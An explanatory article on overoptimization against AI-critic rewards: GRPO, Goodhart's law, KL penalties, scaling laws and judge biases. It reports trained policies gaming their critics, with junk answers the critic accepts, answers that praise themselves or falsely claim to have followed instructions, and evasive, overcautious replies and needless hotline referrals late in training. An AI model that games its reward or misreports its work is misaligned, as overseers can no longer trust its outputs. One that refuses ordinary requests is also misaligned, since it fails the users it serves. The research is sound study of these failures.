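# Overoptimization against rewards from AI critics

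## What is an AI critic, and what is overoptimization?

An AI critic is a language model whose judgments supply the reward for training another language model. Developers use AI critics to grade work that no ordinary program can mark, such as summaries, advice and essays. The critic's score is a proxy for the quality of an answer, and early in training the two usually rise together. With enough training, the score can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

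### How a score trains a model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and picks among them, so one prompt can yield many different answers. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system gives each a number, and training adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Because the score is the only feedback the policy gets, training reinforces a poor answer that scores well just as it would a good one.

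Much recent work uses a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve math problems. In one step of GRPO, the policy might write eight answers to the same prompt. A critic scores them from 0 to 9 and gives, say, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.5. Each answer then receives an advantage, which is its distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

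$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The answer with a score of 8 gets an advantage of about +2.0, the answer with a 3 gets about −1.3, and the 5s get zero. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. Then the policy moves on to new prompts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used 300 steps of 32 prompts each, so a single run produced 76,800 answers for the critic to score.

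The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others in its group. Even a bad answer gains if it outscores the group's average. If all eight answers score the same, the group provides no learning signal, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses the share of such groups as one test of whether a critic is useful for training. Where the critic only accepts or rejects, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of an accepted answer as $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$, where $q$ is the share of the group that the critic accepts. If the critic accepts six of the eight, each of them gets about 0.5. If it accepts only one, that answer gets about 2.5. An answer that tricks the critic therefore gets the largest advantage on prompts where every real attempt fails.

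Developers often restrain the policy with a penalty that grows with its KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how far its outputs have moved. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy, averaged over answers the trained policy writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If each of these answers is now twenty times as probable as it was at the start, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3 nats. *DeepSeekMath* describes such a penalty as the standard guard against overoptimization, though some recent experiments, including the one by Lyu and colleagues, leave it out.

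(The word "critic" has an older use in reinforcement learning, for a network that predicts how much reward the policy will get. GRPO does without that network and uses the group average in its place. An AI critic judges finished answers.)

### Three ways to supply the score

Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the policy declines because this would invade the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. An AI critic can assign a reward to that refusal by comparing it with another answer, scoring it directly, or grading it against a list of criteria.

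The first AI critics compared pairs of replies. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They gave a helpful-only assistant prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The assistant criticized each of its replies using a written principle and then rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. That model then wrote two replies to each prompt. A separate language model, the critic, read both replies and one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and chose between the replies, labeled (A) and (B). Under one principle, the critic picks the less harmful response and favors what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For the wifi request, the critic might put a probability of 0.9 on the refusal and 0.1 on a reply that recommends a hacking app.

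Comparisons like this one train a reward model, which scores one answer at a time. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers reflects the critic's preference. A preference of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of about 2.2, so the refusal might end up at 1.2 and the other reply at −1.0. Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then trained the policy by reinforcement learning on its scores. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when humans make all the comparisons, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI critic makes them. On harmlessness, human guidance in Constitutional AI consisted of the list of principles and a few worked examples.

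A reward model can become outdated during training because it learns from answers the policy wrote beforehand, and the policy soon writes different ones. For this reason, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, also tried replacing the reward model with a language model that scored each answer during training. An AI critic in this role is a judge. Its prompt might read: "Rate the harmlessness of this reply from 1 to 10." Lee and colleagues averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If the judge assigns 0.2 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the reply scores 7.1. Other judges only decide whether an answer is correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, asked their judge eight times whether an answer to a math problem was correct and used the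 share of favorable votes as the reward, so six favorable votes gave a reward of 0.75.

A judge can also work from a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or not met. For the wifi request the rubric might give 5 points for withholding instructions, 3 for explaining why and 2 for suggesting a lawful way to get online. The judge's prompt in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) contains the question, the answer and the numbered criteria, and asks for true or false on each, with a one-sentence reason. The refusal meets two of the criteria and collects 8 points out of 10, a reward of 0.8. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the general rule as

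$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $w_k$ the weight of criterion $c_k$ and $s$ the judge's mark on it. In their terms a constitution lays down principles for every prompt, while a rubric can be specific to one.

The distinction between a direct score and a rubric isn't sharp. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) includes a set-up in which the judge reads a rubric but still returns one overall score. For overoptimization, it matters more whether the policy is trained on the critic's own scores or on those of a reward model trained on the critic's comparisons. The critic's errors affect the policy in both cases, but a reward model adds its own wherever it imitates the critic badly.

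### When the score stops tracking quality

The general problem is older than language models. In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once policymakers use it to steer the economy. This idea is now called Goodhart's law, and its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

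Here the measure is the training score, which the policy learns to raise, whichever form of critic produces it. To find out whether the answers are getting better, researchers need a reference judgment, a more trusted measure that they keep out of the training. It can be a known correct answer, a stronger judge or a group of human readers. Each is still only a proxy for quality, and a stronger judge in particular can make some of the same mistakes as a weaker one.

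Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher training score goes with better answers according to the reference judgment. Comparing the curves for the training score and the reference judgment reveals it. Reward hacking is raising the training score through the critic's errors rather than through better work, so identifying it requires looking at where the gains in score come from. The two usually occur together, but reward hacking can begin while the answers are still improving overall.

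In the classic pattern of overoptimization, a policy's true quality rises and then falls while its reward keeps rising. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, borrowed their design from earlier work on scaling laws for overoptimization. They trained policies against judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. When the training judges gave a score from 0 to 9 without reasoning first, most policies eventually received a 9 from the judge they were trained against. The same policies improved, peaked and then declined when judged by gpt-oss-120b. Kenton and colleagues saw this pattern in mathematics, where correct answers serve as the reference. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73% and then fell as the reward kept rising. They also tracked the correlation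 between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and used a drop in that correlation as their working definition of reward hacking.

Other studies measure a critic's false-positive rate, the share of bad answers that it accepts as good. Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured this rate using strings that contain no mathematics. One of their judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer on 84.7% of 471 problems. During training, they tracked the share of the policy's outputs that were wrong answers of a known junk type that the judge accepted. They recorded exploitation once a type's share had risen five percentage points above its starting level at two checks in a row.

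A count of this kind can rise even if quality stays flat throughout, for example on problems that the policy hardly ever solves. Quality then has no peak, and by the definition above overoptimization starts with the first training step. A falling quality curve means that training damaged the policy, whereas growing acceptance of wrong answers means that the score has become less informative, whether or not the policy lost any ability.

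### Why train on such a score at all?

Developers have little need of an AI critic when a program can check the answer. They can reward the policy for matching the known solution to a math problem or for writing code that passes its tests. Kenton and colleagues list some tasks that a program can't check this way, including summarizing long documents, open-ended research, and value judgments that involve trade-offs. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed rubric scores for the same reason, since many real-world questions require judgment on several criteria at once. Human raters could supply that judgment, but they are slow and expensive. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, and a judge used during training must score tens of thousands of answers even in a small experiment.

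It is hard to say how common AI critics are. Liu and colleagues call feedback from humans or AI "the predominant training paradigm" where nobody can check quality directly, but they don't separate the two sources. Kenton and colleagues make a weaker claim about AI feedback alone, that it has "the potential to become a dominant paradigm". The research is growing fast, though. Of the 19 rubric-based and related methods that Shan and Shao tabulate, 15 date from 2026.

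Reference judgments are hardest to get for the tasks that most need an AI critic. A developer who trains on essays can't easily tell when quality peaked during training, and so can't simply stop there. This difficulty is also why so much of the evidence comes from mathematics. Kenton and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both chose problems with known answers and hid those answers from the policy. That makes overoptimization measurable, but leaves some doubt about how far the results apply to advice or essays.

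One question of wider interest is whether AI critics fare better or worse than reward models trained on human judgments. When Lee and colleagues compared policies trained with AI feedback (RLAIF) and human feedback (RLHF), human evaluators showed no preference between their summaries and rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF. These results compare finished policies, so they don't show which kind of reward would be overoptimized first if training continued.

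Overoptimization also raises the question of how well the critic understands the values it is asked to apply. A model that can usually pick the reply a wise and ethical person would give seems to understand something of what "wise" and "ethical" mean. Yet Bai and colleagues found that overtrained policies could become harsh and give stock reassurances, which few people would call wise. The critic's understanding may have been shallow all along, or it may have been sound for ordinary replies but failed on the unusual ones that long training produces. Or the reward model may have lost part of that understanding when it was trained to copy the critic's judgments.

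## Why does a rising score stop meaning a better answer?

A critic's score mixes the quality of an answer with the critic's own errors, and training rewards both. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of three terms:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

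A critic's scoring error is part bias, which stays the same each time it reads a given answer, and part noise, which changes from one reading to the next. Suppose an essay deserves a 6, but the critic adds 1.5 points for its confident tone. Three readings might give 7, 8 and 7.5, which average to 7.5, still 1.5 points too high.

### Picking the highest score also picks error

The simplest way to use a critic is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Here are six answers scored by a critic whose errors average zero:

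| Answer | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| B | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| C | 5 | +1 | 6 |
| D | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| E | 6 | +2 | 8 |
| F | 7 | −2 | 5 |

Answer E wins with a score 2.5 points above the average. Its quality is only 0.5 above the average, and the other 2 points are error. The best answer, F, gets a 5. The critic's errors average to zero over the six answers, but the winner's score is too high because a large positive error helps an answer win.

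Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for quality and error that are independent and normally distributed. If an answer's score is a certain amount above average, its expected quality is above average by that amount times

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality})+\text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

When quality and the critic's error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so half of the winner's expected lead over the average score is error. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 8 answers has an expected score about 2.0 above average, of which 1.0 is quality. For the best of 100, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.8. A perfect critic choosing among the same 100 answers would pick one with an expected quality about 2.5 above average.

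Statisticians call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives it for systems that repeatedly keep the best-scoring of several candidates, and adds a separate term for any error that all the candidates share. A shared error inflates the winner's score but doesn't change which candidate wins. It cancels out in GRPO, which uses only the differences between scores within a group. The damage in training therefore comes from errors that favor some answers over others. A judge that scores every answer two points too high does no harm, as long as no score is capped at the top of the scale.

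This kind of selection makes the score overstate quality, but it doesn't make quality fall. The highest-scoring of 100 answers is still better, on average, than the highest-scoring of 8. Gao and colleagues point out that under these assumptions quality must keep rising with the score, so the decline they observed needs another cause.

### What averaging can remove

Developers can reduce noise by having the judge repeat each comparison and taking the majority verdict. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's majority verdict. A majority vote over 11 repeats was enough to match the 50-repeat verdict 95% of the time. But the majority verdict still reflects the judge's bias.

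Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, formalize the distinction by splitting the variance of an average score into components. The noise components shrink as the number of scored answers grows. The judge-bias component shrinks only as the number of judges grows, and adding judges to the panel does not remove a bias they all share.

Much of a judge's error can be bias that its repeated votes share, and averaging those votes doesn't remove it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measures how strongly errors correlate across repeated votes by the same judge. If the correlation is ρ, the average of k calls keeps a share ρ + (1 − ρ)/k of a single call's error variance. For Qwen3 judges, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97. At 0.95, five calls keep 96% of the variance, and no number of calls can get below 95%. Accordingly, going from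 one vote to five raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 judge only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The MiniMax judges had correlations of about 0.7, so averaging can remove more of their error variance. These figures come from a benchmark designed to mislead judges, so they may exaggerate the share of bias on ordinary answers.

Noise also does less damage in training than in a single selection. An answer whose score is too high by chance is reinforced once, but the next answer like it may score too low. Over tens of thousands of answers, these accidental updates mostly cancel, whereas a bias toward confident writing pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

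Random labeling errors can become a consistent bias in a reward model, because the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons and whatever it picks up from mistaken labels stays in its weights. A judge that scores answers directly doesn't make its random errors permanent in this way. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) flipped a quarter of the labels and trained five reward models on the same data. Best-of-n selection by the average of the five scores still led to overoptimization, but selection by the lowest score did not.

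### Why quality can fall

Quality falls when satisfying the judge's bias leaves less room for useful content. Suppose an answer has room for ten sentences, each of which can be useful, reassuring or filler. A useful sentence is worth one point to the reader, and the others are worth nothing. The judge gives one point for a useful sentence but 1.5 for a reassuring one.

Suppose an AI critic gives a ten-sentence answer 1 point for each useful sentence, 1.5 for each reassuring one and none for filler, while the answer's quality is the number of useful sentences. The policy starts with four useful sentences, one reassuring sentence and five of filler, for a quality of 4 and a score of 5.5. Early training replaces the filler, leaving seven useful sentences and three reassuring ones, which raises the quality to 7 and the score to 11.5. With no filler left, the score can rise only if reassuring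 sentences replace useful ones, which lowers the quality. Ten reassuring sentences would score 15 and have a quality of 0.

The judge applied the same rule throughout. Raising the score improved the answers while they had filler to lose, but after that the two goals conflicted. A critic's rule can also fail on answers unlike those the critic was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer ones are always better. It learns to reward length, and keeps doing so when the policy's answers grow longer than any in its training data and extra length no longer helps. They attribute most of the decline in their experiments to failures of this kind.

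### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring the whole curve with human readers would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their reference judgment. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized policies against the small models, either by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning (mostly without a KL penalty), and scored the results with the large model.

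They plotted quality against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two formulas fit:

$$Q_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad Q_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

Q is the policy's improvement over the starting policy, measured by the reference model's score in standard deviations. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the reward model's failures reduce it.

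With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the formula for reinforcement learning gives these values:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 55 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

Quality peaks at a divergence of about 7.4 nats. At 55 nats the policy is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse. The curve is fairly flat around the peak, so stopping somewhat late loses little quality. The peak lies at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, so its position is very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to about 20 nats and raises the quality there from 1.36 to 1.79. In the reinforcement learning experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b, while a stayed nearly constant.

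The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to zero divergence, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same change in quality, so a given number of nats doesn't mean the same amount of optimization under both methods.

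The formula also suggests that a developer could improve quality by collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model partway through. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, quality ends up $b\,d \ln k$ higher than with a single reward model. In the example above, replacing the reward model once, halfway to d = 7.39, would leave quality at about 2.6 instead of zero. Gao and colleagues didn't test this result. They derived it by assuming that a and b stay the same at each stage and that the distances add up.

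They also found no simple law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the divergence is at most K, and the reward model learns from M comparisons. The gain in quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, allowing more divergence can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide it. More data raises this limit only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%. In best-of-n experiments over that range, the peak quality followed the square root of ln M closely.

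### What a KL penalty can protect

A KL penalty lowers the score by λ times the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, where λ is a weight the developer chooses. Developers hope that staying close to the starting point keeps the policy where the critic is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail if the critic's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

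To see why, compare two critics. With the first, the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. With the second it is $e^{-t}$, which is not. Now let a policy produce answers with errors above t just often enough, a share 10/t of the time, to raise its average score by at least about 10 points. The rest of the time it behaves as before. The divergence this requires is:

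| Error exceeds | Share of answers | KL, heavy-tailed (nats) | KL, light-tailed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the errors in the critic's scores are heavy-tailed, the policy can get the same gain in score with almost no divergence from the reference policy by producing rarer answers that the critic overrates by more. Nearly all its answers are unchanged, so their average quality hardly moves. In the limiting case, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, the score grows without bound and quality doesn't improve.

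The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. It holds even if error and quality are not independent, but only if scores have no effective upper limit. Under a companion theorem, loosening the penalty makes quality rise without bound if quality and error are light-tailed and independent and quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice.

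They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, comes from a project on AI feedback, and its scores for ordinary model-written text looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings found only very improbable ones with modest scores. Using the best of them 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out rare extreme scores.

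A judge that scores from 0 to 9, or only accepts or rejects, can't make arbitrarily large errors. This rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but not ordinary overoptimization. Suppose a judge votes on each answer to a math problem several times, and the reward is the share of favorable votes. Correct answers get 0.8, a certain kind of junk gets 1.0, and all other answers get 0. The starting policy is correct half the time and writes the junk once in a thousand answers.

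The policy that strikes the best balance between score and penalty has a known form, which Aouad and colleagues also use. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. For the math problem, this gives:

| Penalty weight λ | KL (nats) | Average reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting policy | 0 | 0.40 | 50% |
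| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 98.5% |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 6.7 | 0.996 | 2% |

A strong penalty works well here because the junk starts out rare. As the penalty weakens, the junk's slightly higher score outweighs its rarity, and most answers become junk. The penalty depends on how improbable an answer was at the start, not on how bad it is. If junk had been common and correct answers rare, a strong penalty would have given much less protection.

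This example also fits the explanation that Kwa and colleagues offer for Gao's results. Reward models with light-tailed errors shouldn't be overoptimized if error and quality are independent, yet Gao's policies did decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments were tied to quality, so that the answers with the largest errors tended to be bad ones. A KL penalty doesn't break such a tie. In Gao's experiments it had about the same effect as stopping training early: the policy moved less far, but its quality at any given distance was no better. (Later experiments with stronger critics include cases in which a penalty failed outright.)

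### Which parts hold for AI critics

The split into quality, bias and noise applies to any critic, and so does the selection effect, although the exact share of one half assumes normal, independent errors with the same variance as quality. The proof by Aouad and colleagues that quality can't rise by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ also carries over, because it depends only on how quality varies among the starting policy's answers. Doubling this ceiling would take four times the divergence, even with a perfect judge. The limit based on the number of comparisons has no direct counterpart for a judge that wasn't trained on comparisons for the task.

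The usual argument for a KL penalty is also weaker for a judge. A reward model typically learns from answers written by the starting policy or a similar model, so distance from that policy is a reasonable guide to how unfamiliar the answers are to the reward model. A general-purpose judge isn't trained on that policy's answers, so the answers it misjudges may be close to the policy's usual ones or far from them. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, a judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct solution before any policy training, but this flaw would matter only once a policy began to write such answers.

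Gao's curves describe trained reward models, and there seems to be no reliable fit of them for a judge that supplies the reward directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning formula also describes how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's answers as training moved the policy away from its start. But GPT-4 was the reference for answer quality, not the source of the reward. The methods it studied train a policy directly on a fixed set of preferences, with no separate critic to exploit.

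In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the closest work on judges, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges that compared pairs of new stories throughout training. They used a larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, as the reference. In one run, between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating rose by 163 points with its training judge and fell by 301 with the reference judge. On their Elo scale, this means the training judge would prefer the step-460 policy's story to the step-320 policy's about 72% of the time, and the reference judge only about 15%.

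We would expect this divergence from Gao's theory, but Raychev and colleagues fitted formulas only to the sizes of the judge and the policy. They set aside their fits against KL divergence because they couldn't fully reconstruct how earlier processing had altered the recorded values. In a separate comparison of five penalty strengths, the weakest penalty produced the best stories according to the reference judge. This is also consistent with Gao's curves if none of those runs had gone far enough to reach the peak.

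## What do overoptimized answers look like?

Overoptimized answers usually exaggerate some feature that good answers really have, such as length, without the quality that the feature used to indicate. The main forms are:

| What grows | What it imitates |
|---|---|
| Length, headings and bullet points | Thoroughness and good organization |
| Praise for the question or for the answer itself | Warmth, and success at the task |
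| Condemnation and stock reassurance | Moral seriousness and kindness |
| Disclaimers of competence | Awareness of one's limits |
| Unqualified certainty | Knowledge |
| Favorite words and images | A distinctive voice |

Researchers have seen trained policies come to overuse stock reassurance, disclaimers and favorite words. Most of the evidence about unqualified certainty comes from tests of critics. Such tests show what a policy could gain by exaggerating a feature, but not that any policy has done so.

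### Length and formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge would have called every pair a tie. A similar test paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other one:

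| Judge | Bias toward length | Bias toward markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With Llama 3.3 as the judge, the longer answer won 22 more pairs than it lost. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter answer, but by a margin of only six pairs. Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama 3.3. Some of the formatting effect could reflect better readability, so Soumik showed 30 of the formatting pairs to two people. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

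When the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, but three of them also gave credit for padding.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found no length bias in Claude Opus 4.8, but the sample was very small. The same test also found none in Gemini 2.5 Pro, where Soumik measured a strong length bias, so the test may have failed to detect it.

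Correcting a judge for length can also make it worse, because length is sometimes a sign of quality. In one collection of news summaries, people gave clearly higher ratings to the longer ones. When *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* applied a length correction there, the judge's success at picking the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

Developers who try to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school math problems, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of similar length, about 180 words. The researchers then padded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. The oldest model did no better than chance on the original pairs, but often chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models had been trained on data curated to remove the preference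 for length, and padding made them more likely to choose the wrong answer. A policy trained against one of these newer models might learn to leave out steps that a reader needs.

Developers can also limit length directly. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, notes that reinforcement learning often makes answers much longer, with benefits that rarely justify the cost outside reasoning tasks. Moonshot therefore set a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, cut off answers that exceeded it and gave them a penalty. A limit of this kind stops padding from growing without end, but within the limit a biased critic can still favor it. (Answers trained on rubrics tend to grow in another way, by packing in more claims.)

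### Praise for the question and the answer

Kimi K2 acted as its own critic on tasks that no program could check. The model wrote several answers to a prompt, and a copy of it compared them in pairs, using written rubrics. One set described general qualities of a good answer, such as clarity and keeping to the user's request. Moonshot wrote another set specifically to prevent reward hacking, and it contained two prohibitions.

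The first rule prohibits opening with a compliment, such as "Good question!" A friendly expert might well say this to a student who has asked a good question, but when every answer opens with it, the compliment carries no information about the question and only makes the answer sound warmer.

The second ban is on any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how it met the user's request. An answer might end by stating that it has covered all the points the user raised. That would be true of a complete answer, and a critic checking for completeness might take the statement as evidence instead of counting the points. For tasks with explicit instructions, Moonshot used a separate check for a similar trick, falsely claiming to have followed an instruction.

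These rules suggest that Moonshot had seen such answers in training or expected to, but they don't show how common the answers were. The critic could weigh most of the rubrics against its own judgment, so an answer that broke a rule wouldn't necessarily get a lower score.

### Harshness and stock reassurance

The best-known early example comes from the 2022 Constitutional AI experiment. Bai and colleagues found that when policies were trained for too long against its reward model, some responded too harshly to prompts written to draw out harmful replies. Others added the same comforting phrases to most of their replies to such prompts, telling users that they were valid, valued and cared for.

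One example is a reply to the question of whether white people are superior to other races. It begins well, calling the idea false and harmful and stating that all humans are equal. It then assures the user that it's normal to wonder about this, adds, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are", and offers to listen if the user wants to talk more. The user had shown no sign of distress that would call for this comfort, and the policy was giving similar comfort to almost everyone who sent a hostile prompt.

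Both changes fit the critic's instructions to prefer harmless, ethical and friendly replies. Condemning racism is ethical, comforting people is friendly, and neither is likely to make a reply more harmful. A critic that compares two replies to one prompt also cannot detect that the same sentence appears in thousands of other replies.

Bai and colleagues tried several remedies and judged them mostly by reading the resulting replies. They rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, which seemed to help. They also found that varying the principle from one comparison to the next gave a more robust reward model than using the same one throughout.

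The remaining remedies softened the critic's preferences. Training the reward model on the critic's probabilities gave much better results than training it on hard labels of 1 and 0. But when the critic wrote out its reasoning before choosing, the reasoning usually committed it to one reply, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 anyway. The researchers therefore clamped them to between 0.4 and 0.6, so that 0.99 became 0.6. Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme replies. A looser range of 0.2 to 0.8 helped only slightly.

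Clamping limits how far apart the reward model pushes the scores of two replies. A preference of p calls for a gap of

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap between the two replies' scores is 4.6 for a preference of 0.99 and only 0.4 for a preference of 0.6. No finite gap is large enough for a hard label of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. With clamping, a reply that the critic overwhelmingly prefers gets no more reward from that comparison than one it moderately prefers, which weakens the incentive to produce extreme replies.

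Training on human judgments had also produced a stock phrase. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness, often answered sensitive questions with replies like "I can't answer that". The company had asked its crowdworkers to choose the more harmless reply, and refusing to engage is harmless. For the 2022 comparisons, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply over an evasive one when both were harmless. By that standard, the earlier assistant became less harmless late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive.

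### Disclaiming competence

A year later, another Anthropic team replaced the list of principles with a single one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), an AI critic used this principle to choose the better reply in each of 97,706 pairs, mostly replies to questions about an AI's own motives and conduct. The team trained a reward model on the critic's choices, then trained a policy against it for 500 steps, starting from an assistant already partly trained to be helpful.

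The researchers thought the policy was at its best around step 250. After that it became evasive, and it often opened its replies with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to". They recorded its answers at several stages to the question of whether it would choose immortality or limitless power:

| Training steps | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| 0 | Chooses immortality, which would leave time to gain power as well |
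| 100 | Chooses immortality, warns that limitless power could be dangerous, and adds that the question has no right answer |
| 250 | Declines to choose because it has no desires or goals, and leaves such questions to humans |
| 400 | Declines, and recommends consulting family, friends, doctors, lawyers and counselors |
| 500 | States that it isn't designed to give advice on such questions, and offers resources on counseling and mental health support |

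The answer at step 100 may be the best of the five, since it takes the question seriously and adds a sensible caution. By step 500 the policy treated a party game as a possible mental health emergency. It did the same when a user asked what it would do if it were invisible for a day in a high school. At the start it said it looked forward to spying and pranks, and at step 100 it said it would rather observe people without bothering them. At step 500 it said it wasn't designed for questions about invisibility or high school, and listed support hotlines.

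Good advisers admit their limits, and someone who asks about a dangerous drug interaction should be told that they need a doctor. Admitting limits is an especially good answer to many of the questions used to train this reward model, such as how an AI would assert its independence from humans. But half of the prompts used to train the policy were ordinary requests for help, and the reward model was not trained on comparisons of helpfulness.

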